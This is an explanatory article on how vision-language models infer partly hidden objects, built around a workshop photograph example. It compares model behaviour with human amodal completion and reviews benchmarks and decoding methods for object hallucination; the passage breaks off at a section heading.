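# How vision-language models infer partly hidden objects, and when those inferences can be relied on

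## Partly hidden objects and how vision-language models read an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Photographs rarely show everything in a scene, because objects block one another and the frame cuts things off. A VLM often describes the missing content anyway, inferring it from whatever part is visible, the surrounding scene and the wording of the question. Some of these inferences are as reliable as the rest of the description, but others are invented, and readers often can't tell which from the description's wording.

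Suppose a door frame in the foreground of a workshop photograph hides most of a red cylinder, leaving a narrow vertical strip in view. A user asks what is in the picture, and the model lists a workbench, a vice, a rack of clamps and "a fire extinguisher behind the door frame". The fire extinguisher is a sensible answer and may well be right, but a gas bottle or a length of painted pipe could look the same in that strip. How likely each object is depends on the room as much as on the strip.

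### What is out of view, and what a model claims about it

The red cylinder is under partial occlusion, meaning that another object, the occluder, blocks the camera's view of part of it. Its visible fraction is the share of its image area that remains in view. A wholly hidden object has a visible fraction of zero. A second extinguisher directly behind the door frame, for example, would not appear in the photograph, so any mention of it would rest on contextual inference, a conclusion drawn from the surrounding scene and general knowledge. Truncation occurs when the edge of the picture cuts an object off, as it might cut off the far end of the workbench. The edge doesn't limit how far the unseen part could extend, whereas an occluder does, because anything much wider than the door frame would stick out on the other side.

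A model can also claim more or less about the same hidden thing. In the workshop the claims run roughly from easy to hard:

1. Something red stands behind the door frame.
2. It is a fire extinguisher.
3. There is exactly one, and it stands on the floor just behind the frame.
4. It is charged and ready for use.

The visible strip shows that something is there. Identifying the object requires recognizing it from a fragment, with help from the rest of the room. The camera did not record the region that would show the number and position of the objects. The pressure gauge that would show whether the extinguisher is charged is probably behind the frame, and general knowledge is little help because charged and empty extinguishers stand in the same places and look the same from the side. These questions do not always get harder in this order. For example, a strip covered in rust would reveal something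 about the object's condition before anyone could identify it.

### How people complete partly hidden objects

Human vision works with the same shortage of information. People see far more partly hidden objects than fully visible ones, according to the review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, and they perceive whole objects even though infinitely many completions fit any one view. *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception* (Nanay, 2018) gives the example of a cat behind a picket fence. The viewer's perceptual system represents the parts of the cat behind the pickets, although the eye receives no light from them. Psychologists call this amodal completion.

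The idea of amodal completion goes back to the psychologist Albert Michotte, who presented it with a colleague at a congress in Stockholm in 1951. "Amodal" means that the added part lacks the qualities of the sense involved, which for vision are colour and brightness. *From Michotte Until Today* (Scherzer and Faul, 2019) describes one of Michotte's demonstrations, in which two rectangles lie end to end with a small gap between them. When a pencil covers the gap, they look like one long rectangle passing underneath. Gaetano Kanizsa, who did much to establish the term, is better known for a figure in which three notched black disks make viewers see a bright white triangle lying on top of them, although no triangle is drawn. This is modal completion, because the added surface looks visible.

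Amodal completion does not reveal what is really hidden. Michotte also used triangles with gaps or irregularities in the middle of their outlines. When viewers cover the middle with a pencil, they see a regular triangle, even though they saw the irregular one a moment earlier. *Amodal Completion Revisited* (Gerbino, 2020) concludes from such cases that people complete the object that the fragment evokes, whatever is actually behind the occluder. When something covers half a face, viewers complete the outline of the face, but they do not perceive the eye that is entirely hidden and only know that faces have two. Likewise, a person in the workshop would perceive the cylinder as continuing behind the frame, but could at most suppose that a second one stood beside it.

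Part of this ability appears in infancy. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds an object whose middle was hidden behind a nearer object until the infants lost interest. The infants then saw either one continuous object or two pieces with a gap between them. When the visible ends had moved together, the infants looked longer at the two pieces. Infants look longer at what is new to them, so they had perceived the partly hidden object as a single connected one. *The development of contour processing*, a later review, adds that infants of this age did not perceive the unity of a partly hidden object without motion, and that a narrow occluder made the task easier than a wide one. A still photograph has no motion, so a model has to rely on edges, colours and context alone.

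### From image to text

Many current VLMs have three main parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for the Qwen3-VL family. A model of this kind produces an answer in four steps.

1. Software shrinks the photograph if it is too large and divides it into small square patches.
2. The image encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a piece of the red strip also carries something of the door frame next to it and the room around it.
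3. The projector converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, often combining several into one. The results are called visual tokens.
4. The language model takes the visual tokens and the user's question and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It outputs one, adds it to the text so far and repeats.

In the last step, most current models place the visual tokens before the question, and each token can draw only on those before it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that the visual tokens therefore hold information from the image alone, and the question cannot change them. If a user asks whether the extinguisher is charged, the question affects only which of the stored information the later computation uses. The model does not go back and examine the strip more closely. Some designs differ, such as Google's T5Gemma 2, which processes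 the image and question together in an encoder where tokens can also draw on those after them.

### Where detail can drop out

Resizing is the easiest loss to calculate. Suppose the workshop photograph measures 3,840 by 2,160 pixels and the red strip is 60 pixels wide. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for the Claude models, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels and two resolution tiers, the higher one for Claude 4.7 and later. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra and lets developers choose a level of detail. Their rules give these widths for the strip:

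| Setting | Photograph after resizing | Strip's width | Width in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 3,840 × 2,160 | 60 pixels | 1.9 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 2,576 × 1,449 | 40 pixels | 1.4 |
| Claude, standard tier | 1,456 × 819 | 23 pixels | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 288 | 8 pixels | 0.25 |

At original detail, part of a printed label on the strip might be legible. At low detail, every patch that covers part of the strip also covers door frame or wall. The model can probably still detect the strip's colour, since the strip is tall and crosses many patches, but it is unlikely to read any lettering. The detail setting can therefore change which claims the same model and photograph support, and the person reading the answer may never see that setting.

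The model then compresses the image further. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages their vectors down to 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Qwen3-VL combines only four vectors into one. It also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model, to keep fine detail alongside the overall picture.

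Researchers disagree about how much information is lost in the projector. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) took the vectors for a large set of images and listed each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the projector. About half the neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. Yet in an image-matching test on birds, Qwen2.5-VL found a correct first match 10.65% of the time with the vectors from after the projector, against 4.23% with those from before, so a change in neighbours evidently doesn't have to mean that information was lost. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured loss more directly, by comparing how well a predictor performs on the vectors from each side of the projector, and found a drop of less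 than 2% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

In a second test, which bears more directly on small fragments, Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild each patch's original vector from the projector's output. They found that models tended to struggle with questions about the areas that were poorly rebuilt. Asked for the fifth number in one photograph, LLaVA wrongly answered "18", and several of the worst-rebuilt patches lay on the part of the image that held the answer. So a projector may well preserve the fact that something red is present but lose detail about the needle of a gauge.

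A VLM can also fail to use information that is intact in its encoder's output. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that VLMs failed to judge the slant of textured surfaces, even though simple classifiers trained on the encoders' internal vectors could recover the geometry for four models with different encoders. The paper locates the bottleneck in the step from vision to language. A wrong answer about a visible strip therefore doesn't prove that the encoder missed it.

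### Where general knowledge enters

The language model fills in what the image doesn't show. It has learned from text the statistics of ordinary descriptions, such as which objects tend to be in workshops and which words tend to follow others. In a list of workshop equipment, "extinguisher" is very likely to come after "a fire", almost regardless of the picture.

Training on images adds to this. The Qwen team sampled well-known things more heavily than rare ones, and replaced thin captions with longer, machine-written ones that also describe an object's surroundings. This is a reasonable way to teach recognition, but it probably also biases the model towards common objects when the view is poor. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that a VLM can fail to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts each handle separately,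 if the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to join them. A rare object, such as an unusual red cylinder, might be one such concept.

General knowledge can even override something in plain view. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, gave models a photograph and a sentence with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the photograph the women play soccer and some men play volleyball, but the sentence alone suggests volleyball. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions about what each picture showed. On the items where Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word that the text suggested, it confirmed 92.9% of the time that the right thing was in the picture, but it rejected the false alternatives, such as women playing volleyball, only 16.1% of the time. A model that tends to say yes would produce much the same pattern,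 because the right answer was always yes to the first kind of question and always no to the second.

Evidence from inside the network avoids that problem. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images altered so that the number of some feature differs from the familiar one, such as a chicken with three legs. The researchers trained small classifiers to read the count from each layer of the language model. When Qwen models gave the familiar, wrong number, the correct count was strongly readable at a middle layer before the familiar one took over in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Being able to read a number from a layer does not prove that the model was using it there, but in a good share of these errors the visual evidence had clearly reached the language model.

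People, by contrast, tend to perceive hidden shapes according to the structure of the visible parts. Gerbino reports Michotte's view that this structure overrides past experience when the two conflict, which is why the viewer with the pencil sees a regular triangle. The comparison with VLMs is limited because completing an outline and naming an object are different tasks, but it is still a reason not to assume that a VLM reaches its answer about a hidden object the way a person would.

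### Correct answers and supported answers

Suppose someone walks round the door frame and finds a fire extinguisher, as the model had answered. The photograph may still not have supported that answer. If a red gas bottle in the same spot would have left the same strip visible, the model would have received the same image and, random variation aside, given the same answer, which would have been wrong. An image supports a claim when the claim is true in every complete scene compatible with the image, an idea that has a formal version. A correct answer without this support is a lucky guess, even if it was likely to be right.

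*Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table with two visible objects of the same kind and a larger object hiding part of the surface. The image supports the conclusion that there are at least two objects of that kind, but not that there are exactly two, because another could be in the hidden area.

How demanding this standard is depends on which scenes count as compatible. Without any restriction, a photograph rules out very little, and the red strip could be the edge of a painted plank. Wang and colleagues limit the possibilities by building their tabletop scenes from 38 categories of everyday object, plus a set of larger objects to hide them. A real workshop has no such list, so someone has to decide whether possibilities like the painted plank are worth considering.

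How a model words an inference also matters. "The red strip is probably part of a fire extinguisher" is worded as a guess. If a gauge is hidden behind the door frame, "The gauge is in the green" is a hallucination, because it states as seen something the image does not contain. This is true even if the gauge really is in the green. The psychologist Kurt Koffka illustrated the same problem in people with a courtroom example, in which a lawyer cross-examines a witness about a revolver that may have been under a book. Another psychologist, Wolfgang Metzger, thought the setting unnatural because it forces people to separate "what certainly was perceived from what was only suspected".

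An accuracy score does not make that separation. Wang and colleagues note that datasets of synthetic scenes often take the right answer from the complete scene, including its hidden parts. If the area behind the large object on the table is empty, the recorded answer is two. A model that answers "exactly two" is marked correct, while one that answers "at least two", which is all the image supports, may be marked wrong.

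## How scene context and visible evidence combine in an answer

The workshop photograph contains two kinds of evidence about the red cylinder: the visible strip and the room around it. Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability, gives the right way to combine them. A VLM doesn't work through the theorem when it answers, but the theorem shows what a well-judged answer would be, so it helps show where a model's answer goes wrong.

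### The odds rule

The theorem is simplest when written in odds:

**odds after seeing the fragment = odds from context × likelihood ratio of the fragment**

The odds from context are the probability of the first candidate divided by the probability of the second, before anyone looks closely at the strip. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this strip if the first candidate is behind the door frame, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is.

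Suppose, for illustration, that workshops like this one have nine fire extinguishers for every red gas cylinder. The odds from context are then 9:1 for an extinguisher. Suppose also that the strip has a rounded shoulder, which is three times as likely with a gas cylinder as with an extinguisher. The likelihood ratio for an extinguisher is then 1/3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3:1, or a 75% chance of an extinguisher. "Fire extinguisher" is still the better answer, even though the strip alone favors a gas cylinder.

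If the same strip appears in a photograph of a site where the two objects are equally common, the odds from context are 1:1, the combined odds are 1:3, and the chance of an extinguisher is 25%. A model that kept using the workshop's 9:1 would wrongly estimate 75%, even if it read the strip perfectly. A sharper camera would help only if it revealed something new about the object.

| How strongly the strip favours a gas cylinder | Chance of an extinguisher, context 9:1 | Chance of an extinguisher, context 1:1 |
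|---|---|---|
| 27 to 1 | 25% | 4% |
| 9 to 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 90% | 50% |

As the door frame covers more of the cylinder, the strip distinguishes less between the candidates and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. In the last row, the strip has no effect and the answer is the prior.

Real cases usually have more than two candidates. Each candidate's weight from context is then multiplied by how well it explains the strip, and the results are scaled to add up to 100%. Someone also has to estimate these numbers, because nobody keeps statistics on such specific scenes. Even a 75% chance is not enough to support the claim that the object is a fire extinguisher.

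### A shrinking car

The scores inside a VLM show a pattern similar to the table's last row. A model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) made three versions of a picture, shrinking a car while keeping a person the same size. The logit for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while the logit for "person" barely changed.

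They then changed the opening words of the prompt from "In this picture," to "On the road,". For the picture with the smallest car, the logit for "car" rose considerably. It also rose when they replaced the picture with a blank image, so the word "road" was enough to make a car likelier without any help from the pixels. (Later sections cover what models do when the relevant image is missing altogether.)

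One scene at three sizes is too little evidence to establish a linear relationship. The effect of "On the road," is reasonable because roads tend to have cars on them, but it becomes a mistake when the model reports the car as visible.

### Objects in unexpected places

Early tests of hallucination focused on invented objects. CHAIR, from 2018, compares a model's description of a picture with a list of what is there, and reports the share of mentioned objects that are absent and the share of sentences that mention at least one absent object. A model can improve its score by naming fewer things. POPE, from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a truck in the image?". Half the objects asked about are present. The absent ones come in three sets: chosen at random, common in the dataset, or closely related to what is in the picture. The last set is the hardest because context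 favours the wrong answer.

POPE is less useful for testing the opposite problem, in which an object is present but the context makes it unlikely. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) set out to test both problems. They began with a pilot of 50 POPE questions, 25 with the answer "yes" and 25 with "no", and changed the object in each question while keeping the photograph and the correct answer. For a photograph of a baseball field, they replaced a question about a bat with one about a vehicle that was also there. For a photograph of a field with a cow, they replaced a question about an absent truck with one about an absent sheep.

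Four models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects it finds, and the scores here average F1 for "yes" and F1 for "no". When half the answers are "yes", this average is usually close to the percentage correct, so guessing would score about 50. With 50 hand-picked questions, a score of 60 has a margin of error of around 14 points either way. The fall is far too big to be chance, but the pilot can't show how far scores would fall on a wider set.

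The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. To find unexpected objects, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, without the photograph, and asked whether a smaller object would be there. They kept the smaller objects for which GPT-5 answered "no". To find plausible absent objects, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, and took the names that best fitted a similar photograph. They checked 300 questions by hand and found six errors. Of the rest, they judged 169 to be strong cases of misleading context and 125 to be borderline.

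| Model | F1 on POPE | F1 on ORIC | Unexpected objects missed | Expected objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29% | 13% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 | 19% | 32% |
| Molmo-7B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 7% | 46% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62% | 8% |

(GPT-5's 13% is worked out from its overall share of "yes" answers, because the recall printed for it doesn't fit the other columns.)

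On this larger set the fall is about 10 points for the best models, much less than in the pilot. The models also trade one kind of error for the other. Molmo answers "yes" readily, so it misses few objects but reports many that aren't there, while GLM does the reverse. A single score hides this difference, and which error matters more depends on the use. Reporting an object that isn't there is the worse error when someone needs a fire extinguisher in an emergency, but missing one is worse when the object is a stray gas cylinder. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for models in use at the end of 2026.

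A model can score lower on ORIC without giving context too much weight. In the workshop example, someone who applied the odds rule perfectly and had to pick one answer would say "extinguisher" every time, and would be wrong in the 25% of cases where the object was a gas cylinder. ORIC is in effect a collection of cases like that 25%, so any model that uses context sensibly would do worse on it than on ordinary photographs, where using context helps.

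GPT-5 missed about 16% of ORIC's large unexpected objects, compared with 6% of the large objects in POPE. Of all the results, this looks most like context overriding a clear view, because the visible evidence for an object that fills a good part of the picture should outweigh almost any prior expectation. However, some of the missed objects may have been partly hidden or wrongly labelled.

### Same photograph, different object

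Low-level visual difficulty could still explain the pilot's result. Li and colleagues argue that it can't because the images are identical, but the object in question changes, and its size, sharpness and visible fraction change with it. For example, a bat in a batter's hands and a vehicle at the edge of the field are not equally easy to see. The full benchmark has the same problem because its unexpected objects all come from the smaller half of each photograph's contents. About 45% of them count as small, compared with 28% in POPE.

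The published results by object size allow a rough correction for the different mix of sizes in POPE and ORIC. GPT-5 found about 88% of the objects present in POPE and about 72% of those present in ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix of small, medium and large objects, the 88% would have been about 85%, so the difference in sizes accounts for roughly 3 of the 16 points. For Qwen3-VL, it accounts for roughly 3 of 14 points.

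Context doesn't account for all of the remaining 13 points for GPT-5, though. The size categories are broad, and the benchmark doesn't record how much of each object is hidden. Objects that don't belong in a scene may well be in the background more often, behind objects that do. A cleaner test would be to paste the same object, at the same size and behind the same occluder, into a room where it belongs and one where it doesn't.

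The results for absent objects avoid this difficulty, because something that isn't there has no size. GPT-5 correctly rejected 96% of absent objects when Li and colleagues chose them at random, and 84% when they chose plausible ones. But an object can fit a picture well because it resembles something in it, so a model that reports a sheep in a field with a cow may be relying on the field, or it may have mistaken the cow for a sheep.

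### Similar objects in two pictures

Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *What's in Common?* while testing something else. Their benchmark, Common-O, shows a model two pictures, each with three to seven household objects, and asks which objects appear in both. They took the photographs themselves and generated the other images with a game engine, so none of the pictures could have been in the models' training data. The best models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, got 35% of the questions right. When the researchers asked about one object in one picture, the models scored between 65% and 85%.

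Scores were lower when the shared objects were similar to one another. For most of the models, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was modest, between −0.3 and −0.4. Ross and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying on co-occurrence, so that a fork in one picture makes a spoon seem likely as well. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the length of the list of shared objects could also explain the correlation. Their measure uses the most similar pair on the list, and longer lists tend to contain a closer pair because they have more pairs. Longer lists are also harder to get completely right, which the scoring requires.

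Strict scoring also explains part of the gap between 35% and the single-picture results. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 88% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right 36% of the time. Common-O is therefore stronger evidence that small errors add up across a long list than that models use co-occurrence to fill in the list. Similarly, when a model is asked for an inventory of a room, the list as a whole is much less reliable than any one item on it.

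### Questions that assume an object

Context can come from the question as well as the picture. If a user asks "How full is the gas cylinder behind the door frame?", the wording implies that there is one. A model can reasonably treat this as evidence that the cylinder exists, because in everyday conversation people seldom ask about things that don't. The wording is less reliable evidence when the user is only guessing that the cylinder is there.

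Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measured how much this matters with a benchmark called HalluScope. For every photograph, they chose one object that was present, one absent object picked at random, and one that was absent but plausible. They picked the plausible object using pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would by chance. For a baseball game, they chose a bat (present), a statue (random) and a baseball cap (plausible). They asked whether each was in the picture, then asked a fourth question that assumed the cap was there: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" A model passed the fourth question if it pointed out that there was no cap.

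| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | Absent object assumed by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

These results are for the 3,000 photographs whose objects came from COCO's labels. A second set, in which a detection model found the objects, showed much the same pattern.

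The change from the third column to the fourth probably overstates the effect of the assumption. A model can say that an object is absent by answering "no" to a yes-or-no question, and random guessing would get half of these questions right. A question about a logo leads the model to describe one, so it has to point out without being asked that the object is absent. The meaning of "absent" is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers relied on a detector and a VLM to confirm it. They could have counted a cap mostly hidden behind another player as absent.

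Models differ greatly, but the practical advice is to ask about a hidden area without implying what is there. A question such as "What, if anything, is behind the door frame?" leaves the model to judge from the picture whether an object is present, whereas "How full is the gas cylinder?" makes it more likely to infer a cylinder because the wording implies there is one.

### Whether the encoder or the language model is at fault

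If a model relies on context when it shouldn't, the reason could be that the image encoder reads the fragment badly or that the language model gives the reading too little weight. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, tried to separate these causes in LLaVA-1.5. They took the POPE questions that the full model had answered wrongly and tested its encoder, a version of CLIP, on its own. They compared each picture with the phrase "A photo of a" followed by the object's name, and treated a close enough match as a "yes". The encoder was right on 83% of these questions. They concluded that the encoder can detect what the full model gets wrong, and that the language model's priors are mainly responsible for the errors.

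The published accuracy, precision and recall don't support this. They imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, so most of the errors the paper calls hallucinations were objects LLaVA had missed. They also imply that the encoder test answered "yes" about 96% of the time. A test that always answered "yes" would have been right about 82% of the time. On the objects LLaVA had invented, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. The studies of internal layers described earlier are much better evidence that visual information can be present and go unused, because classifiers could recover the correct count or slant from inside a model that answered wrongly.

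The second experiment compared LLaVA's answers with those its language model gave from the question alone. Ren and colleagues measured how much the two sets of probabilities differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence averaged 1.20 when LLaVA's answer was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. In one example, a larger LLaVA model answered "seven" both without an image and when shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs.

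Wrong answers therefore lie closer to the answer the model would have given without the image, but the odds rule predicts this even for a model that weighs everything correctly. When the view is poor, the likelihood ratio is near 1, so the answer stays close to the prior and is more often wrong. The dwarfs example is stronger evidence against the language model than the averages are, provided all six dwarfs were easy to see.

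### Subtracting the text-only answer

Whatever the cause, one remedy is to weaken the prior as the model writes. This is the idea of contrastive decoding. In NoLan's version, it works as follows:

1. The model computes a logit for every possible next word from the image, the question and the answer so far.
2. It does the same again without the image.
3. Software subtracts the second set of logits from the first. The difference is the amount by which the image raised or lowered each word.
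4. It multiplies this difference by a number, α, and adds it to the original logits.
5. It turns the result into probabilities, picks a word, adds it to the answer and starts again.

With α at 1, the simplest setting, the new logits are twice the logits with the image minus the logits without it. Because logits are logarithms of odds, this counts the evidence from the image twice and the prior once. Suppose the question alone gives odds of 9:1 for an extinguisher, and the image reduces them to 3:1. The new odds are 3 × 3 ÷ 9, or 1:1.

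That is an improvement if the 9:1 was too high. At the site where the right answer is 25%, it moves the model's estimate from 75% to 50%. If the 9:1 was correct, the same step makes a good estimate worse. Contrastive decoding doesn't detect which case applies. A variant called NoLan-Plus adjusts α, raising it from 0.8 towards 1.6 as the two sets of probabilities get closer. At the average distances Ren and colleagues report, however, α would be about 1.6 for wrong answers and 1.4 for right ones, so the adjustment hardly distinguishes between them.

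The method also has an important limit for hidden objects. It weakens priors that come from language but strengthens those that come from the visible scene, because the run without the image removes the room as well as the strip. If the prior odds of 9:1 come from seeing a workshop, and the question alone gives 1:1, then the model's 3:1 becomes 3 × 3 ÷ 1, or 9:1, and its confidence in the extinguisher rises from 75% to 90%.

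On POPE, the gains are real but not quite what the method's name, No-Language-Hallucination Decoding, suggests. NoLan-Plus improved accuracy by up to 8.4 points across three older open models. On the 3,000 questions with randomly chosen absent objects, its published scores imply the following changes:

| Model | Accuracy | Present objects missed | Absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.3% → 87.0% | 408 → 358 | 93 → 32 |
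| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7% → 88.6% | 481 → 245 | 8 → 96 |

The method removed two thirds of LLaVA's invented objects, but it made inventions twelve times as common in the newer Qwen model. Qwen's accuracy rose only because the model missed far fewer objects that were there. The method would therefore make Qwen worse for uses where inventing an object is a more serious error than missing one.

Part of the improvement may also come from reduced randomness. Ren and colleagues compare NoLan with ordinary sampling, in which the model sometimes picks a less probable word. Counting the image's evidence twice tends to make the leading answer more probable, so the model picks the others less often. Always taking the most probable word has a similar effect without NoLan's second run, which adds about 37% to the time each word takes. Ma and colleagues did this with the same LLaVA model and the same kind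 of questions and got 88.7%, which is higher than NoLan-Plus. On questions about closely related absent objects, they got 81.1%, against 83.8% for NoLan-Plus, so NoLan probably still helps somewhat where priors are most misleading. The two teams' set-ups may have differed in other ways.

An older method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), subtracts the logits for a distorted copy of the image instead of removing the image. Khayatan and colleagues found that VCD lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy on plausible absent objects from 85.3% to 80.6%, while its results on present and random objects hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if VCD strengthened the influence of the visible scene. However, they used sampling for VCD and the most probable word for everything else, which could account for some of the loss. Ma and colleagues also found that VCD scored slightly below the plain model in several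 of their comparisons.

### Training against misleading context

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-style questions about photographs outside the benchmark. The correct answer to half of them was "yes". The model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer earned one point for being right and one for following the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. The model had to write out its reasoning, but the reward did not depend on whether that reasoning was sound.

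After training, the model's F1 on ORIC rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from absent objects, which the model wrongly reported 10% of the time, down from 15%. It missed 24% of unexpected objects, down from 25%. So the training did more to stop the model from reporting expected objects that were absent than to help it notice unexpected ones that were present. Li and colleagues also report a gain of 3 points on AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, but they used only 200 of its questions, so the gain amounts to about six answers and could easily be chance.

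Khayatan and colleagues trained models to handle questions with false assumptions, using about 20,000 pairs of answers. Training raised the probability of the answer in each pair that matched the image more closely, relative to the other answer. They produced many of the pairs by giving the model a true or misleading hint about what was in the picture. After training, LLaVA-1.5 went from rejecting 6% of HalluScope's false assumptions to rejecting 85%, and Qwen2-VL went from 58% to 83%.

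The training also made both models less accurate on questions about things that really are there. On CP-Bench, a separate benchmark that includes questions with both true and false assumptions, LLaVA's accuracy on the true ones fell from 100% to 72%, and Qwen2-VL's fell from 88% to 70%. The original LLaVA accepted practically every assumption, so its 100% was not evidence that it could tell true assumptions from false ones, and the trained model is clearly better at doing so. But the trained model is also more likely to tell a user who asks about the extinguisher behind the door frame that there isn't one, even though the red strip is visible.

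## Completing an object that is partly in view

Someone who looks at the workshop photograph and names the fire extinguisher behind the door frame has done several things at once, usually without noticing. The task has roughly five steps, and a VLM can fail at any of them:

1. Notice that the object is incomplete, so that the red strip counts as part of something wider.
2. Assign the border to the occluder. The straight edge where red meets wood is the edge of the door frame, not of the cylinder.
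3. Identify the object from what remains in view.
4. Infer its hidden shape and parts, such as the far side of the cylinder and the hose.
5. Estimate how much of it is hidden.

The steps depend on one another, and later ones can affect earlier ones. If a model treats the straight edge as the cylinder's own boundary, it has no basis for inferring that part of the cylinder is hidden. But if it has already recognised the object as an extinguisher, it can infer that the visible strip is too narrow to be the whole object.

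### Borders and names

Assigning the border is harder when the occluder is out of focus. If the photographer focused on the workbench, the door frame in the foreground is blurry, and so is the edge where it meets the red strip. People take the blur as a sign that the edge belongs to the frame. Herrington and Swift (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that blurring an occluder's edge easily misleads multimodal models about depth. They suspect that the models follow a verbal rule, "sharp edge means closer". Here, that rule would put the cylinder in front of the frame.

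Depth-estimation software has a related problem. *RealOOB* (2026) reports that depth maps that look crisp often contain no measurable step where one object actually passes in front of another.

VLMs seem to do better at naming the object. Tousi (2025) found that VLMs' errors under occlusion resembled people's, while most vision-only models became much less accurate and favoured certain categories regardless of the picture. Mistaking a gas bottle for a fire extinguisher would be a humanlike error, which makes it understandable but also hard for a reader to catch.

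### How O-Bench works

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested the other steps with a benchmark called O-Bench. In an ordinary photograph nobody knows for certain what an occluder hides, so they started from objects in full view and covered them up:

1. They selected 20,000 objects from SA-1B, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. Nothing hid these objects, and the edge of the picture did not cut them off.
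2. GPT-4o suggested something that might plausibly appear in each scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background.
3. Software pasted the new object into the photograph at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o chose the most natural result.
4. The researchers went through 40,000 of these composites by hand and kept 1,365.

In O-Bench, the original photograph shows exactly what the pasted object covers. Liu and colleagues rejected images in which the target had become unrecognisable, and their questions name the target, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can identify a partly hidden object. It also includes no wholly hidden objects.

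They wrote 4,588 multiple-choice questions of five kinds and put them to 22 models, 12 of them open. Three volunteers each answered 500 questions, 100 of each kind. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The scores are percentages correct:

| Question | Chance | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the second object partly hide the first? | 50.0 | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
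| Is this object partly hidden? | 50.0 | 51.6 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25.0 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 51.1 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Questions that need the complete object and its context | 25.0 | 36.3 | 41.8 | 37.4 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25.0 | 24.1 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| Average | 35.0 | 47.1 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

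Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 22 models, scored 27 points below the human volunteers. Three volunteers are too few to show how much people differ, but individual differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The models did worst at estimating what share of an object was hidden, where they barely beat guessing. The volunteers did remarkably well on this task, given that the answers were ranges only five percentage points wide.

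Some of the questions in the fourth row test more than completion. One asked how many tyres a partly hidden truck had, and only two models gave the correct answer, 12. A side view of a truck doesn't show all its tyres even when nothing blocks the view, so answering correctly depends on knowing how trucks are built.

### Taking the fragment for the whole

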